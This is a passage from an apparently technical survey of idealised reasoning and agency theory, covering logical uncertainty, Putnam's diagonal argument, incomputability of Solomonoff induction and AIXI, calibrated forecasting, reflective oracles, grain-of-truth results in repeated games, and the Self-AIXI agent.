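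*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves that a different algorithm does learn the right probability for questions that fast programs cannot tell from coin tosses. The algorithm looks for a simple class of similar questions and uses the share of them that turned out to be true as its estimate.

### Three difficulty settings

In October 2015 Garrabrant divided the general problem into three levels by how long the slow program takes. The sampled programs get about $A(n)$ steps to predict bit $n$, where $A$ is a fast-growing function, and the predictor that runs them gets about $A(n)^2$.

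| Level | Time $E$ takes to produce bit $n$ | Earlier bits the predictor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most $A(n+1)$ | All of them |
| 2 | Always finite, with no such limit | Possibly only a few |
| 3 | Possibly infinite | Possibly only a few, and some never have an answer |

At level 1, the predictor may still be unable to compute the next bit, because $A(n+1)$ is much larger than $A(n)^2$. But it knows every earlier bit, so it never has to use a guess in place of an observation. Garrabrant considered this level almost completely solved, though he thought its assumption unrealistic. The SIA counterexample belongs to level 2. Mathematics as a whole belongs to level 3 if $E$ prints 1 for provable sentences and 0 for disprovable ones, because $E$ then runs forever on sentences that are neither. At that level, only predictions for questions that $E$ eventually answers count.

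The solution for level 1 in *Subsequence Induction (draft)* lets a program abstain on some bits, where the algorithm treats it as agreeing with the overall prediction. Suppose the overall probability of a 1 is 0.5, one program gives 0.8, a second abstains, and the bit is 1. The first program's weight then grows by a factor of 1.6 relative to the second's. A program that predicts only one kind of question well can gain influence over those questions without losing weight on the others.

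The draft's guarantee covers every sufficiently fast program that chooses which bits to predict. The algorithm gives the true values of those bits a joint probability that is at least a fixed fraction of the one the program gives them. When the draft appeared, all attempts to extend the method beyond level 1 had failed. According to Garrabrant, one of the most valuable properties achievable at level 1 is provably impossible at level 2.

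### Many guesses about the same unknown bit

Delayed answers cause trouble at level 2 even if programs ignore their earlier guesses. *second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback* considers a function $f$ that behaves like a fair coin and sets $E(n)=f(k)$, where $k$ is the largest square number up to $n$. The bits at positions 10,000 through 10,200 are then all equal, because the next square is 10,201. A fast predictor has to guess all 201 bits before it learns any of them.

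The right probability is always one half. A gambling program could instead give 1 a probability of two thirds throughout the block. If the bits are all 1, each bit improves the gambling program's record by a factor of 4/3 relative to a program that always answers one half, for a total factor of about $10^{25}$. If the program gambles only on a few blocks, each vastly longer than the last, one lucky block more than makes up for all its earlier losses. It loses the lead again after an unlucky block but regains it infinitely often, so the program that always answers one half never keeps the lead permanently.

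Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. In their example, forecasters predict the first toss of a fair coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, always before learning how the coin landed. Each forecaster's loss is the sum of its squared errors. After three tosses and 111 predictions, a forecaster that always answers one half has lost 27.75, and one that is always certain of heads has lost at most 111. If the fourth toss lands heads, the second forecaster loses nothing over the next 1,000 predictions, so its total is still at most 111, while the first forecaster's total rises to 277.75.

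An opposite gambler profits in the same way from tails. No forecaster can keep up with both, because it would have to lean toward the correct side of every fair coin. So if the comparison includes both gamblers, no forecaster can guarantee that its average loss will approach that of the best forecaster so far. This guarantee is a standard goal in online learning, where it is achievable if the answers arrive promptly.

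Their alternative is an algorithm called EvOp. It compares each pair of forecasters only on predictions they made after learning the outcome of the previous prediction in the comparison. Each coin then counts at most once, however often the forecasters predict it. A gambler's average loss is 0.5 per coin, against 0.25 for the sensible forecaster, and the gambler cannot make up the difference in one long block. EvOp then follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison, after penalizing forecasters that come later in a fixed list.

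If some forecaster gives the best possible probabilities on a subsequence, and the outcome of every prediction in it is eventually revealed, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to the same probabilities. The theorem does not cover cases where the available forecasters are good but not optimal. It also assumes that the outcomes are generated by chance. The authors expect the result to hold for deterministic computations that look random to every fast forecaster, but they had no satisfactory definition of "random" for forecasters with limited time. They write that calling their bounds "weak" is "an understatement", and convergence may be extremely slow because the comparisons use so few predictions.

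### The universal prior applied to sentences

cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, set the time limits aside and asked whether the full universal prior could handle logical uncertainty. One assigns every sentence of arithmetic a number and searches through all proofs in order of length. After finding a proof of sentence $N$, one tells the prior that bit $N$ of an unknown sequence is 1. After finding a disproof, one tells it that the bit is 0. The prior can take in these bits in any order, because it gives a probability to every possible sequence.

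The probability of a provable sentence reaches 1 no later than when the search finds its proof. The proposal's author hoped that the probability would get close to 1 much earlier, because the prior would learn the regularities of mathematics from the bits it had seen. For example, the prior might learn that $B$ is provable whenever $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" are both provable.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked what results supported this hope. A 2011 theorem shows that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the regular part of a partly unpredictable sequence, but it does not cover general relations between bits that are all still unknown. If a computable rule makes two future bits equal, Solomonoff induction is known to predict the later one correctly once it has seen all the bits before it. But logical uncertainty requires sensible probabilities for both bits while both are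 still unknown, and as far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved that Solomonoff induction gives them the same probability at that stage.

The author accepted the objection and retracted the post, explaining that its central claim was unproved. The author had wrongly assumed that if a hypothesis has positive prior probability and the data agree with it, its probability must rise to 1. The author gave as a counterexample a prior that divides its weight equally between two rules. One rule sets all even-numbered bits to 0 and makes the odd ones random, and the other does the reverse.

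If every bit is 0, each odd bit doubles the odds in favour of the rule about odd bits, and each even bit halves them again. The probability that all even bits are 0 therefore alternates between one half and one third forever. Before each even bit, the prior assigns 0 a probability of only two thirds, although every even bit so far has been 0. The author did not expect the universal prior to behave like this with computable hypotheses, but could not prove that it does not.

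In the discussion, Garrabrant showed how a hypothesis can gain influence by predicting one kind of bit well and then distort the predictions for another kind. Suppose every even bit is 1, the odd bits follow no computable rule, and the prior includes a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. With each odd bit, its weight doubles relative to hypotheses that give both values a probability of 1/2. If it then gives an even bit a 90% probability of being 0, its relative weight falls by a factor of ten, but four more odd bits are enough to recover the loss. This can repeat forever. cousin_it replied that this is a problem for Bayesian updating in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the prior gives the real world a probability of zero. He considered mathematics such a case, since no hypothesis available to a bounded reasoner predicts all of it, and said that logical induction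 avoids the problem by allowing hypotheses to be tested on part of the sequence.

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a problem that would remain even if the prior did learn every regularity. A short program can search all proofs up to a length of, say, $10^{100}$, print the answers it finds and toss a coin for every other sentence. This program fits every bit that the prior could receive in practice, and it is hard to think of a similarly short program that does as well by a different method. The prior would therefore put almost all its weight on programs that find the answers by brute force, which are no use to a bounded reasoner. cousin_it suggested a prior that rewards fast programs, such as the speed prior. Charlie Steiner, also a commenter, pointed out that rewarding speed alone would favour a table of stored answers, so the prior has to weigh speed against length.

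## Observations that depend on the agent's own predictions

In the examples so far, the environment's next output never depended on what the agent expected. But another program can run a bounded agent, find out what it is about to predict or do, and then do something else. Such a program is a diagonal environment, and one exists for every computable predictor or agent.

### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic construction in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to reduce inductive reasoning to a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam expected such a formula to be computable and to eventually detect any computable pattern. Putnam proved that no formula can meet both conditions.

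Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence of bits. We can construct such a sequence by making each bit a 0 if the predictor, given the earlier bits, gives probability above one half to a 1, and making it a 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half.

Laplace's rule, the formula behind the sunrise estimate, makes a simple example. After $n$ bits of which $k$ were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being a 1. The construction begins as follows:

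| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates forever. Laplace's rule misses this because it counts the bits and ignores their order.

A predictor that can recognise alternation has a different diagonal sequence. One example is the earlier mixture of a 7-bit program that tosses a fair coin and a 10-bit program that prints 010101… forever. It starts by giving 0 a probability of 5/9, so its diagonal sequence starts with a 1, which eliminates the alternating program. From then on the mixture gives both bits a probability of one half, and the construction produces a 1 every time, so the diagonal sequence is all 1s. Adding a program that prints only 1s would let the mixture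 learn to predict this sequence, but the enlarged mixture would have a different diagonal sequence.

For the time-bounded mixture, the missing program is short but too slow. It needs only the mixture's fixed procedure and the limits $l$ and $t$, so it easily fits within $l$ bits. But running the mixture takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per prediction, and a predictor may use only $t$. No predictor within the limits can produce the sequence in a faster way, because the mixture would then learn it.

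The harm to the mixture's predictions is limited, however. Suppose a predictor that gives the actual bit a probability $p$ loses $\log_2(1/p)$ points. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff Induction* that, on any sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor in it with prior weight $w$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$. If the mixture contains the 7-bit coin, which loses exactly one point per bit, it can lose at most 7 points more than the coin over the whole sequence. On its diagonal sequence, the mixture also loses at least one point per bit, so its probabilities must approach one half.

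### Solomonoff induction and its approximations

Solomonoff induction detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. An algorithm can approximate the prior probability of a string from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that not all of these ratios can be approximated from below.

Suppose a program could calculate rising lower bounds on the probability that Solomonoff induction gives the next bit. It could then consider longer and longer runs of 1s, calculating these bounds for another 1 after each run. Since an endless run of 1s is computable, Solomonoff induction would learn it, so at some point the bound would pass one half. The program would print the run up to that point, add a 0, and start a new run. The resulting sequence would be computable, but Solomonoff induction would give the wrong bit a probability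 above one half infinitely often. This contradicts its guarantee of learning every computable rule.

The predictions are only limit computable, meaning that some program, run for longer and longer, gives answers that converge to the right probability. The answers may rise and fall along the way, so one cannot tell when they are close. Making a prediction requires stopping the program at some point, and Sterkenburg points out that if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor. Like every such predictor, it has a diagonal sequence. Neth's dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction rests on this fact.

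### Diagonal environments for AIXI and AIXItl

Leike and Hutter use a diagonal environment to prove that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onward.

This environment has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's prior. As AIXI acts, it receives no reward and learns to expect none, so its expected average reward tends to zero. The environment has assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight has not fallen below $w$. It would give an average reward of 1 after a deviation, so deviating is worth at least $w$. AIXI must therefore deviate once it expects less than $w$ from carrying on. But the environment gives no reward only because AIXI never deviates, so the assumption leads to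 a contradiction.

AIXItl is computable, so this environment, $D$, exists for AIXItl. In each cycle, $D$ runs AIXItl on the history, compares the result with the action it receives, and sets the reward accordingly. AIXItl gets no reward in $D$, however long it runs, while an agent that took a different action in the first cycle would get a reward of 1 in every cycle.

$D$ has to repeat AIXItl's whole setup before the first percept and then about $2^l\cdot t$ steps in each cycle. But $D$ is short because AIXItl's own code is short, and the universal prior ignores running time, so it gives $D$ substantial weight. A candidate that could show that $D$ fits the history, and that AIXItl was about to press the left button, could claim a high value for pressing the right one.

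No candidate can do this by simulation, since $D$ needs about $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as a candidate has. A short proof of what AIXItl is about to do would avoid the simulation, but if the formal system proves only truths, a candidate can prove that AIXItl will press left only when some other claim is high enough to keep it pressing left. Otherwise, the candidate could use the proof to make the highest claim for pressing right. AIXItl would then press right, and the candidate would have proved something false.

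Larger limits would help against this $D$. A candidate with several times $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle can simulate the smaller agent, once it has worked through the setup, and then press the other button. But the larger AIXItl has its own diagonal environment, which again needs $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as any of its candidates, with the new value of $l$. AIXItl failed the original hash game only for a narrow range of limits, whereas a designer who knows the limits in advance can build a diagonal environment in which it fails, whatever those limits are.

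### What limit computability allows

Leike and Hutter also ask whether AIXI's choices are at least limit computable. They argue that an ideal that is not limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research, because ordinary computation could not approach it. They find that Hutter's infinite-lifetime version of AIXI, which discounts later rewards, is not limit computable, and they trace this to two features.

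The first difficulty is that, as with UCAI, no amount of calculation can confirm an exact tie between actions. An $\varepsilon$-optimal agent avoids this because it only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Once it has estimated each action's value to within $\varepsilon/2$, it can take the action with the highest estimate.

The other feature is that Hutter's definition for an infinite lifetime counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. The definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. Limit computation also cannot determine whether an environment will go on forever. Leike and Hutter therefore use a different definition that counts every reward the agent receives,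 even if the environment later ends.

With both changes, AIXI has an $\varepsilon$-optimal version that is limit computable for every universal machine. The first change alone is not enough, because for some universal machines no $\varepsilon$-optimal agent under Hutter's infinite-lifetime definition is limit computable if $\varepsilon$ is small. For an agent with a finite lifetime, $\varepsilon$-optimality alone is enough.

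Limit computability is still weaker than computability. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to an environment whose observations spell out the number of a program. Pressing the left button then gives a reward of 1/2 in each later cycle. Pressing the right button gives a reward of 1 if the program eventually halts, and otherwise ends the environment. Any agent whose value is always within 1/9 of the best possible must press right exactly when the program halts. This would solve the halting problem, so no such agent is computable. An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy would be computable if the agent knew its environment, the environment was certain to continue, and the discounting was computable.

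In practice, limit computability allows an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time, like the simpler method that Leike contrasts with AIXItl. Giving this algorithm a computable deadline makes it a computable agent, which has its own diagonal environment.

### Calibrated forecasts

Statisticians met the same problem when they asked whether a forecaster could be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster's prior assigns probability 1 to the forecaster being calibrated. Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated for all possible weather, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*.

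In Oakes's example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points above the forecast. If the forecast is higher than 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. No forecast equals the chance that results from it.

An even simpler, deterministic rule is that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Except for how it handles ties, this is Putnam's construction again. Every forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it.

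Calibration is a weak requirement. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. Even so, no deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration for every sequence of outcomes.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against nature. They prove that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can bring its probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as it likes, whatever the sequence. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain such results by showing how a forecaster can make new errors tend to offset old ones.

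Suppose it has rained on 10 more of the days with a 49% forecast than it should have, and on 10 fewer of the days with a 51% forecast. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. If it rains, forecasting 49% raises the first error to 10.51, while forecasting 51% cuts the second to 9.51. If it stays dry, forecasting 49% cuts the first error to 9.51, while forecasting 51% raises the second to 10.51. Whether or not it rains, the average size of the two errors is expected to rise by only 0.005.

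This works only if the weather does not depend on which forecast the forecaster draws, though it may depend on the forecaster's method and the probability of each forecast. If it always rains when the drawn forecast is below 50%, for example, the guarantee fails. Very little randomness is needed. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found that it is enough to round a deterministic forecast up or down at random.

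Foster and Hart also describe a weaker standard, continuous calibration, that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee even if nature sees each forecast in advance. This standard pools days with nearly equal forecasts before comparing the forecasts with the weather. A forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% can pass even if it rains on every 49.9% day and no others, because it rains on half of the pooled days. They note that calibration of either kind involves no actual prediction of the weather, since the forecaster only keeps its past record in balance.

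A time-bounded mixture that contains biased coins behaves similarly on its diagonal sequence. Its probabilities approach one half, and so does the share of 1s in the sequence. If the share stayed at 60%, a biased coin would lose only 0.97 points per bit. The mixture's average loss would then fall below one point per bit, which cannot happen on its diagonal sequence.

Randomness can help an agent too. If AIXItl chose between its two buttons by a coin toss in one cycle out of a thousand, and $D$ could not reproduce the toss, AIXItl would deviate after about 2,000 cycles on average and receive a reward of 1 per cycle from then on. But it could expect at most half of the available reward in an environment that rewards only whichever button it is less likely to press. Tosses from a pseudorandom generator whose seed is part of AIXItl's code would not help in either case, because the environment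 could compute them.

### Priors for everything one can define

Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that any attempt to address these results with a prior that also covers incomputable hypotheses must fail. In Berry's paradox, a phrase like "the smallest integer not definable in under twelve words" appears to define that integer in under twelve words.

Let $P$ be any probability distribution over the positive integers, and let $x$ be the smallest integer whose probability under $P$ is below an extremely small threshold that is easy to write down, such as $10^{-1000}$. If $P$ gives each integer $n$ a probability of $2^{-n}$, then $x$ is 3,322 for this threshold. The phrase "the smallest integer whose probability under $P$ is below $10^{-1000}$" is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should not give $x$ such a low probability, but $P$ does by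 the definition of $x$.

Wei Dai also gave a version that does not assume that short descriptions deserve high probability. It uses a sequence of thresholds that shrink extremely fast to build a new distribution $P'$, which gives probability $3^{-n}$ to the smallest integer whose probability under $P$ is below the $n$th threshold. Elsewhere $P'$ is a rescaled copy of $P$. The ratio of $P'$ to $P$ then grows without limit, so $P$ does not give every integer at least a fixed fraction of its probability under $P'$. Defining $P'$ may require a slightly more expressive language than defining $P$, but a prior for that language would have the same problem with a distribution defined in a still richer one.

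The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes a related argument from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose a generalised Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis expressible in some logic, and an alien claims to have a device that decides whether any given sentence of that logic is true. The logic cannot describe the device, so the prior gives the alien's claim a probability of zero, whereas a person would give it a small positive probability.

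One commenter on the post objected that such a device is inconceivable because one could ask it about its own answers. The post's author replied that the device judges only sentences of the original logic, and that a richer logic can describe it without contradiction. Another commenter objected to the Berry argument, saying that Solomonoff induction would not count the phrase as a description of $x$ because nobody can compute $x$ from it. The author replied that we cannot be sure physics rules out a machine that finds $x$ and displays it.

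Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Wei Dai, gave a different defense of the universal prior. He argued that it does not need to assume that the universe is computable, because it is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities. The bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ on its extra loss holds for every sequence, including incomputable ones. A person whose reasoning is computable therefore cannot beat it by more than a fixed number of points, even if they correctly believe that physics is incomputable.

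Wei Dai responded with a betting game in which a person would still do better. The bits are runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the run lengths come from the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. A bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A person who knows the rule can bet on 1 every time, because the runs soon become so long that the payments add up to far more than 1 before the next 0.

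An agent that uses the universal prior assigns a probability above $2^{-100}$ to a run ending at some easily described length, such as twice the length of the last run. It bets on 0 there, loses $2^{-100}$, and makes similar mistakes in later runs, so its total shortfall grows without limit. Yudkowsky's bound does not rule this out because it covers computable probabilities, and the person is reasoning about a distribution that nobody can compute. The person can still sometimes prove that one strategy is better than another under that distribution. Wei Dai conceded that a person will often be unable to prove which option is better, and that choosing in those cases would require a theory of mathematical uncertainty.

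### Whether a predictor can be universal

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses of "universal". In one, a predictor is universally reliable if it learns the truth in every environment that might exist. Solomonoff induction achieves this if every possible environment is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this assumption by saying that every known physical system is computable. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate, because the limits of computation restrict people who design predictors but may not restrict nature.

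A predictor could instead be universally optimal, meaning that it does about as well as any predictor that anyone could use. This fits Yudkowsky's defence and requires no assumption about nature. But if the usable predictors are the computable ones, the mixture of them all is not usable, because it is not computable. Sterkenburg shows that allowing limit-computable predictors does not help, because the diagonal argument applies to them as well. The same happens at every higher level of incomputability, so he concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

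Putnam believed that working scientists escape the argument because they keep the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and so eventually adopt any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and that no computable process can supply all the computable ones. A Bayesian predictor with the same supply would do equally well. Since both methods depend on the hypotheses they receive, Sterkenburg considers it more useful to ask what kinds of data a learner's assumptions suit than to try to make the learner universal.

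## Agents whose hypotheses include themselves

A Bayesian agent can learn only what its hypotheses describe, and none of the agents discussed so far has a usable hypothesis that describes the agent itself. This matters when the agent's environment contains a copy of it, another agent of the same kind, or the machine it runs on. The main proposals for solving this problem give agents access to a special oracle or have them predict their own actions.

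### Why universal agents are missing from their own hypotheses

AIXI considers every environment that a program can produce. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of these environments contains an exact copy of AIXI. Solomonoff induction has the same problem. It learns any computable sequence, but jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, considers environments that contain a Solomonoff inductor. The output of such an environment may be uncomputable if it depends on the inductor's predictions.

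The universal prior gives weight to environments that contain a copy of AIXItl. As with AIXItl's diagonal environment, however, simulating the copy would take about $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as a candidate program has. AIXItl is therefore logically uncertain about its own behaviour, just as it is about whether a string is a hash.

A candidate can still look for patterns. Suppose two copies of AIXItl each press a button in every cycle, see what the other pressed, and earn a reward if they match. They always match because both run the same program on the same history. If both have pressed left fifty times, two short environment programs fit equally well, one where the other player always presses left and one where it always presses the same button as the agent. These programs predict different results if the agent presses right. Simulating the copy would help determine which prediction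 is correct, but no candidate can do this within its time limit.

### An agent inside a body

In AIXI's formula, actions enter the environment from outside, and the agent chooses every later action by the same maximisation. The formula has no term for an event that changes how the agent computes. Researchers at MIRI designed two games to show how this omission could make a physical machine running AIXItl do worse.

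In the first game, a robot called Rob runs AIXItl and carries cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, has cargo worth \$100 and will trade if Rob commits in advance. Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and checks that they contain a short program for dropping the cargo. AIXItl controls only the register that holds its next action, so it cannot arrange the other seven as Omega requires and never makes the trade, however long it trains. A small fixed program that rewrites its own registers can make the trade.

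The second game needs no access to memory. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets nothing. If Omega defects, both get 1. The long computation needed to work out how to exploit Omega heats Rob up, so Omega defects whenever Rob is hot. Rob would do best to stay cool and get 2, but a Rob that runs AIXItl goes through its whole list of candidates in every cycle, so it is always hot and gets 1.

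Some readers replied that the first game reveals a fault in Rob's wiring. A robot that cannot turn right would also fail at some tasks, whatever program controlled it. One could connect AIXItl's output to all the registers, but MIRI answered that the machine might then stop being AIXItl after one step, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. Another reader suggested an outer program that stores a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl writes, and then restores the backup. This would let Rob meet Omega's demand while still running AIXItl, though AIXItl would not understand that losing the backup would end its existence.

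Readers also pointed out that humans cannot rewrite their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat. This is a fair objection to treating the games as a test of ordinary intelligence. MIRI claimed only that AIXItl is not the ideal for machines that are part of their environment.

A more difficult question is whether AIXI could learn that it has a body. Its defenders argued that Solomonoff induction can find a model of physics in which a robot with a camera and motors behaves almost exactly as AIXI does. The model would correctly predict that the agent's choices have no effect once the motors break. Critics answered that AIXI would still plan as if it would keep choosing the best action, whatever happened to its processor. It would have no reason to protect its memory from a cosmic ray unless it expected the damage to reduce its rewards in some way other than by impairing its choices.

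AIXI has hypotheses in which another program takes over its output channel, but that program must be computable, so it cannot be AIXI. AIXI would also need to give such a hypothesis substantial weight before the first takeover, when no observation yet supports it, because a careless experiment with its own code may leave it unable to try another. Better wiring therefore solves the problem of Omega's registers, but an agent that can rewrite itself still needs to predict what the rewritten agent will do.

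### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a way for programs to reason about programs as powerful as themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. Each question consists of a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. The oracle must answer yes if $T$ prints a 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and no if $T$ prints a 0 with probability greater than $1-p$. Otherwise, the oracle may answer at random.

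A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the oracle's answer. This might seem to lead to a contradiction. The table shows what happens for different ways the oracle can answer.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program prints a 1 | Answer required by the definition |
|---|---|---|
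| 100% | 0% | No |
| 70% | 30% | No |
| 50% | 50% | Either |
| 0% | 100% | Yes |

Only the 50% row is consistent. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time for the program to print a 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program prints a 1 with probability 0.3, prints a 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so that every program's output probabilities sum to 1. A program can find the resulting probability to any precision by asking the oracle about one threshold after another.

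This freedom prevents the oracle from solving the halting problem. For a program that prints a 1 if another program halts and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes if the other program halts, but may also answer yes if it does not. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that no single program can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle it might consult.

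Their main result is that an agent with an oracle can belong to its own hypothesis class. They form a weighted mixture, like AIXI's, of all the environments that programs with the oracle can produce. A program with the same oracle can compute this mixture, so the class includes environments that use it.

The class then includes even the mixture's diagonal environment. Let $E$ be a program that checks whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above one half of being a 1, and prints a 0 if so and a 1 if not. Suppose $E$ has 10% of the weight and the other hypotheses together give a 1 a probability of 0.6. The mixture's probability of a 1 is at least 0.54 whichever bit $E$ prints, so $E$ prints a 0. $E$ gave this bit a probability of 1 and the others gave it 0.4, so the odds in favour of $E$ rise by a factor of 2.5.

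Now suppose $E$ has half the weight. If $E$ were certain to print a 0, the mixture's probability of a 1 would be 0.3, and $E$ would have to print a 1. If $E$ were certain to print a 1, that probability would be 0.8, and $E$ would have to print a 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle randomizes, answering yes 60% of the time. $E$ then prints a 1 with probability 0.4, and the mixture's probability of a 1 is one half. The mixture can learn $E$ because $E$ is one of its hypotheses, whereas a computable predictor can never learn its diagonal sequence.

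The oracle also removes the difficulty with ties that stops UCAI from deciding. To compare two buttons whose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that prints a 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V_{\text{left}}-V_{\text{right}}+1\bigr)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. With values of 0.30 and 0.25, the probability is 0.525, so the oracle answers yes and the agent presses left. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but either button is then optimal.

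Leike and colleagues give an algorithm whose answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. At stage $k$, it chooses approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, and checks that no answer breaks the rules. It then looks for a consistent way to extend this table of answers to stage $k+1$, and goes back to an earlier stage if it finds none. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers eventually settle.

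Nobody can tell when they have settled. The number of possible tables also grows extremely fast, reaching about $10^{30}$ for the first ten questions.

### Agents that share an oracle

A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the other players' actual strategies. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with such priors learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors are over that class.

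Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so the class is consistent. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, makes the class inconsistent, because the best response may then lie outside it. Strategies that use a reflective oracle form a much larger consistent class, which includes every computable strategy.

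A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn the rules of the game. In matching pennies, the first player wins if both press the same button, and the second wins if they press different ones. Leike and colleagues describe a first player who repeats left, left, right, and a second who always presses left. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win two thirds by always pressing right, but with dogmatic priors, both players keep to their strategies forever.

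Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. They draw an environment at random from their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. This makes them explore enough for their play to approach a Nash equilibrium, even if they do not know the game at the start.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes and extends this work. The 2016 proofs used oracles for binary outputs. The new version handles larger sets of symbols and keeps actions separate from percepts, so one oracle can serve players with different actions. It also gives a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game and do not explore deliberately.

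In matching pennies, such players approach pressing each button half the time if they care almost only about the current round. A Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both buttons have exactly the same expected reward. The oracle can make the expected rewards equal by how it completes programs that never finish, and its random answers then break the tie.

Many reflective oracles exist, but all players must use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for separate agents but more reasonable for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, since it can use one oracle for both itself and its environment.

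### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI evaluates an action by assuming that it will choose the best action in every later cycle. Self-AIXI uses a prediction of what it will actually do. Write $\xi$ for its mixture over environments, $\zeta$ for its mixture over policies it might be following, and $h$ for the history. Its next action is

$$a=\arg\max_{a}V_\xi^{\zeta}(ha)$$

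where the value is the expected reward from taking $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts. There is only one maximisation, so Self-AIXI doesn't have to search for the best plan. Some practical learning systems do something similar when they train a model to imitate the results of a costly search and use it to guide later choices.

An agent that predicts its own actions poorly can undervalue a good option. Suppose the left button ends the game with a reward of 1. The right button leads to a second choice, in which one button gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. AIXI assumes it will choose correctly, so it values the right button at 10. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 5% chance of choosing correctly, it values the right button at 0.5 and presses left, even though it would have chosen correctly at the second choice.

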